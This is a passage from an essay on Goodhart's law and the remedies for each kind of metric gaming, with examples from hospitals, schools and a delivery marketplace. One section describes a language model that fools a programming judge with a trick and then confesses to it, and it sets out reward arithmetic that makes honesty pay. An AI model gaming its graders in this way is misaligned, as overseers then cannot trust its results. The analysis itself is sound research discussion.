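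The remedy depends on whether the rewarded behavior causes the desired outcome. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) describes a hypothetical teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. The teacher starts giving marks for questions, and students respond by asking pointless ones. If good questions help students learn, the teacher was right about the cause and can fix the rule by rewarding only good questions. If curious students both ask more questions and learn more, but the questions don't help them learn, no rule about questions will help.

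A designer who fully understands the causes can also produce such an effect. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who builds so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), which studies agents scored on their reports, the designer's own best rule causes the shift in the agents' behavior.

Honest reports don't correct a designer's causal mistake. Parents can truthfully report every book they buy, and stronger incentives only lead them to buy more. The designer needs causal knowledge, and getting it can be as hard as solving a causal discovery problem. But varying the incentives can help produce that knowledge, as the car insurer's trial discounts did.

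### Agents with other aims

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects into two kinds. In one, agents exploit a metric that the designer would have used anyway. In the other, which they call cobra effects, the designer's reward creates the motive. The name comes from a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. The story may not be true, but it shows why catching lies isn't enough. Checking for false reports could catch someone who claimed twice for the same cobra, but not a breeder who handed in a real dead cobra each time.

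Real cases often mix the two. In the 2000s, English hospitals had targets for how long patients waited in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals canceled scheduled operations to free up staff, or made patients wait outside in ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were seen within that time.

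Some of the gap may not be false reporting, even though it looks like it. Suppose a hospital starts the clock when a patient comes through the door. A patient who waits an hour in an ambulance outside and three and a half hours inside will report a wait of over four hours, while the hospital records less than four. Both figures are correct, so auditors would find nothing wrong with the hospital's records. To close this part of the gap, the target would have to count time from the ambulance's arrival.

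The table shows which remedies can reach each effect:

| Effect | Does truthful reporting remove it? | Can rewards for actions remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional, ordinary noise | No | No, but they can pay for better measurement | Statistical correction |
| Regressional, enormous errors | No | No | Measuring top scorers again, less extreme selection |
| Extremal | No | No, and stronger rewards can make it worse | Limits on rewards, new data as agents approach them |
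| Causal | No | No, but varying them can reveal causes | Experiments |
| Adversarial, false reports | Yes | Not by themselves | Audits |
| Adversarial, tampering | No | Not by themselves | A second instrument |
| Adversarial, action gaming | No | Yes, if gaming and useful work have different observable effects | A measure of the goal that earns no reward |

Using several metrics can help with more than one of these. Averaging them reduces noise if their errors are independent, and agents find it harder to game them all at once. Thomas and Uminsky mention the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and began using seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. But adding metrics doesn't help with something that none of them measures. A marketplace that scored sellers on both their on-time rate and their average delivery time would still reward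 them for no longer serving the villages.

### Would honest reporting abolish Goodhart's law?

The best argument that it would is that sellers could truthfully report their actions as well as the metric. The seller at 95% would then admit to refusing village orders, and the marketplace could withhold its badge.

OpenAI trains models to make such admissions, but a model can report honestly and still game its task. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model writes a "confession" after its main answer. Its reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and nothing it admits counts against it. In an example on OpenAI's alignment blog, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick. It earns the most reward by using the trick and then confessing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026),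 the researchers compare this to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

The developer could instead cancel the main reward whenever the model confessed to a trick. Let the main reward be 1 and the reward for an honest confession be c. Suppose that a false confession fools its judge half the time. A model that uses the trick and lies about it then earns 0.5 + 0.5c on average. One that works honestly and says so earns 0.1 + c, which is more if c is above 0.8. Honest reports can therefore end gaming if the designer acts on them and rewards honesty enough that agents stay honest despite the consequences.

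Even then, agents can report only what they know. A seller that scores 2 doesn't know how much of its score is luck. The sellers that delivered five days sooner may not know that buyers would have preferred two, and parents who admit to buying books can't tell the school whether books help. Honest reports also can't supply a goal that the designer hasn't settled on. Manheim points out that when committee members want incompatible things, there may be no metric that tracks what they all want. Honest reporting could at most eliminate the adversarial effects that agents understand.

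### Do the four effects overlap?

Manheim and Garrabrant say the effects "often occur together". Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software that gives high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. The example is extremal because the gibberish is unlike anything students normally write. It is also causal, because adding sophisticated words doesn't improve an essay, and adversarial if a student submits the gibberish to get a better grade. Gao and colleagues describe causal effects as a generalization of regressional ones.

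*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad, and that it refers to agents while the other categories are statistical. It also doubts that regressional effects have much to do with the original law. Goodhart was writing about central banks, which in the 1970s targeted quantities that had moved with inflation, and the relationship then broke down. In the example with normal errors, the relationship between score and quality does not change. A score of 2 means an expected quality of 1 both before and after the marketplace starts choosing sellers by score.

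These objections are fair if the purpose is to put each failure in exactly one category, but they matter less to a designer looking for a remedy. "Adversarial" describes who caused a failure and the other terms describe how it happened, so a designer can ask both questions about the same case. Making the essay software detect gibberish would address the extremal problem no matter who wrote the essay. Punishing students who submit gibberish would address only the adversarial problem, and the software would still overrate an honest student who uses too many long words.

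The remedy for a Goodhart effect can also depend on who caused it. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher's altering of test scores as a causal effect if the teacher is the designer, but as an adversarial effect if someone else uses the scores to judge the teacher. Audits make sense only in the adversarial case.

### When many agents share one metric

So far, each agent's score has depended mostly on what that agent does. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) adds the costs that agents impose on one another when they respond to the same classifier.

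Suppose ten sellers on the marketplace are all like the one at 86%, with 80 town orders and 20 village orders each. If one of them refuses village orders, the villagers buy from the other nine. Suppose the sellers that still serve the villages share all 200 village orders equally and continue to deliver half of them on time:

| Sellers still serving the villages | Village orders each | On-time rate of each |
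|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 86% |
| 5 | 40 | 80% |
| 1 | 200 | 63% |

A seller that refuses village orders has a rate of 95% whatever the others do. Accepting them lowers a seller's rate by 9 percentage points when all the other sellers accept them too, and by 32 when none do. A bonus just large enough to keep a seller in the villages while all the others stay will therefore stop working once a few leave, even though every seller reports honestly and none has become worse at delivering.

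The marketplace could offer a bonus large enough to keep the last remaining seller, but if all the sellers stayed, it would overpay them. A joint rule requiring every seller with a badge to accept an equal share of village orders would cost less. Each seller would have 20 village orders and a rate of 86%, and none could raise its rate by passing those orders on to the others. The best remaining way to do so would be to hire couriers.
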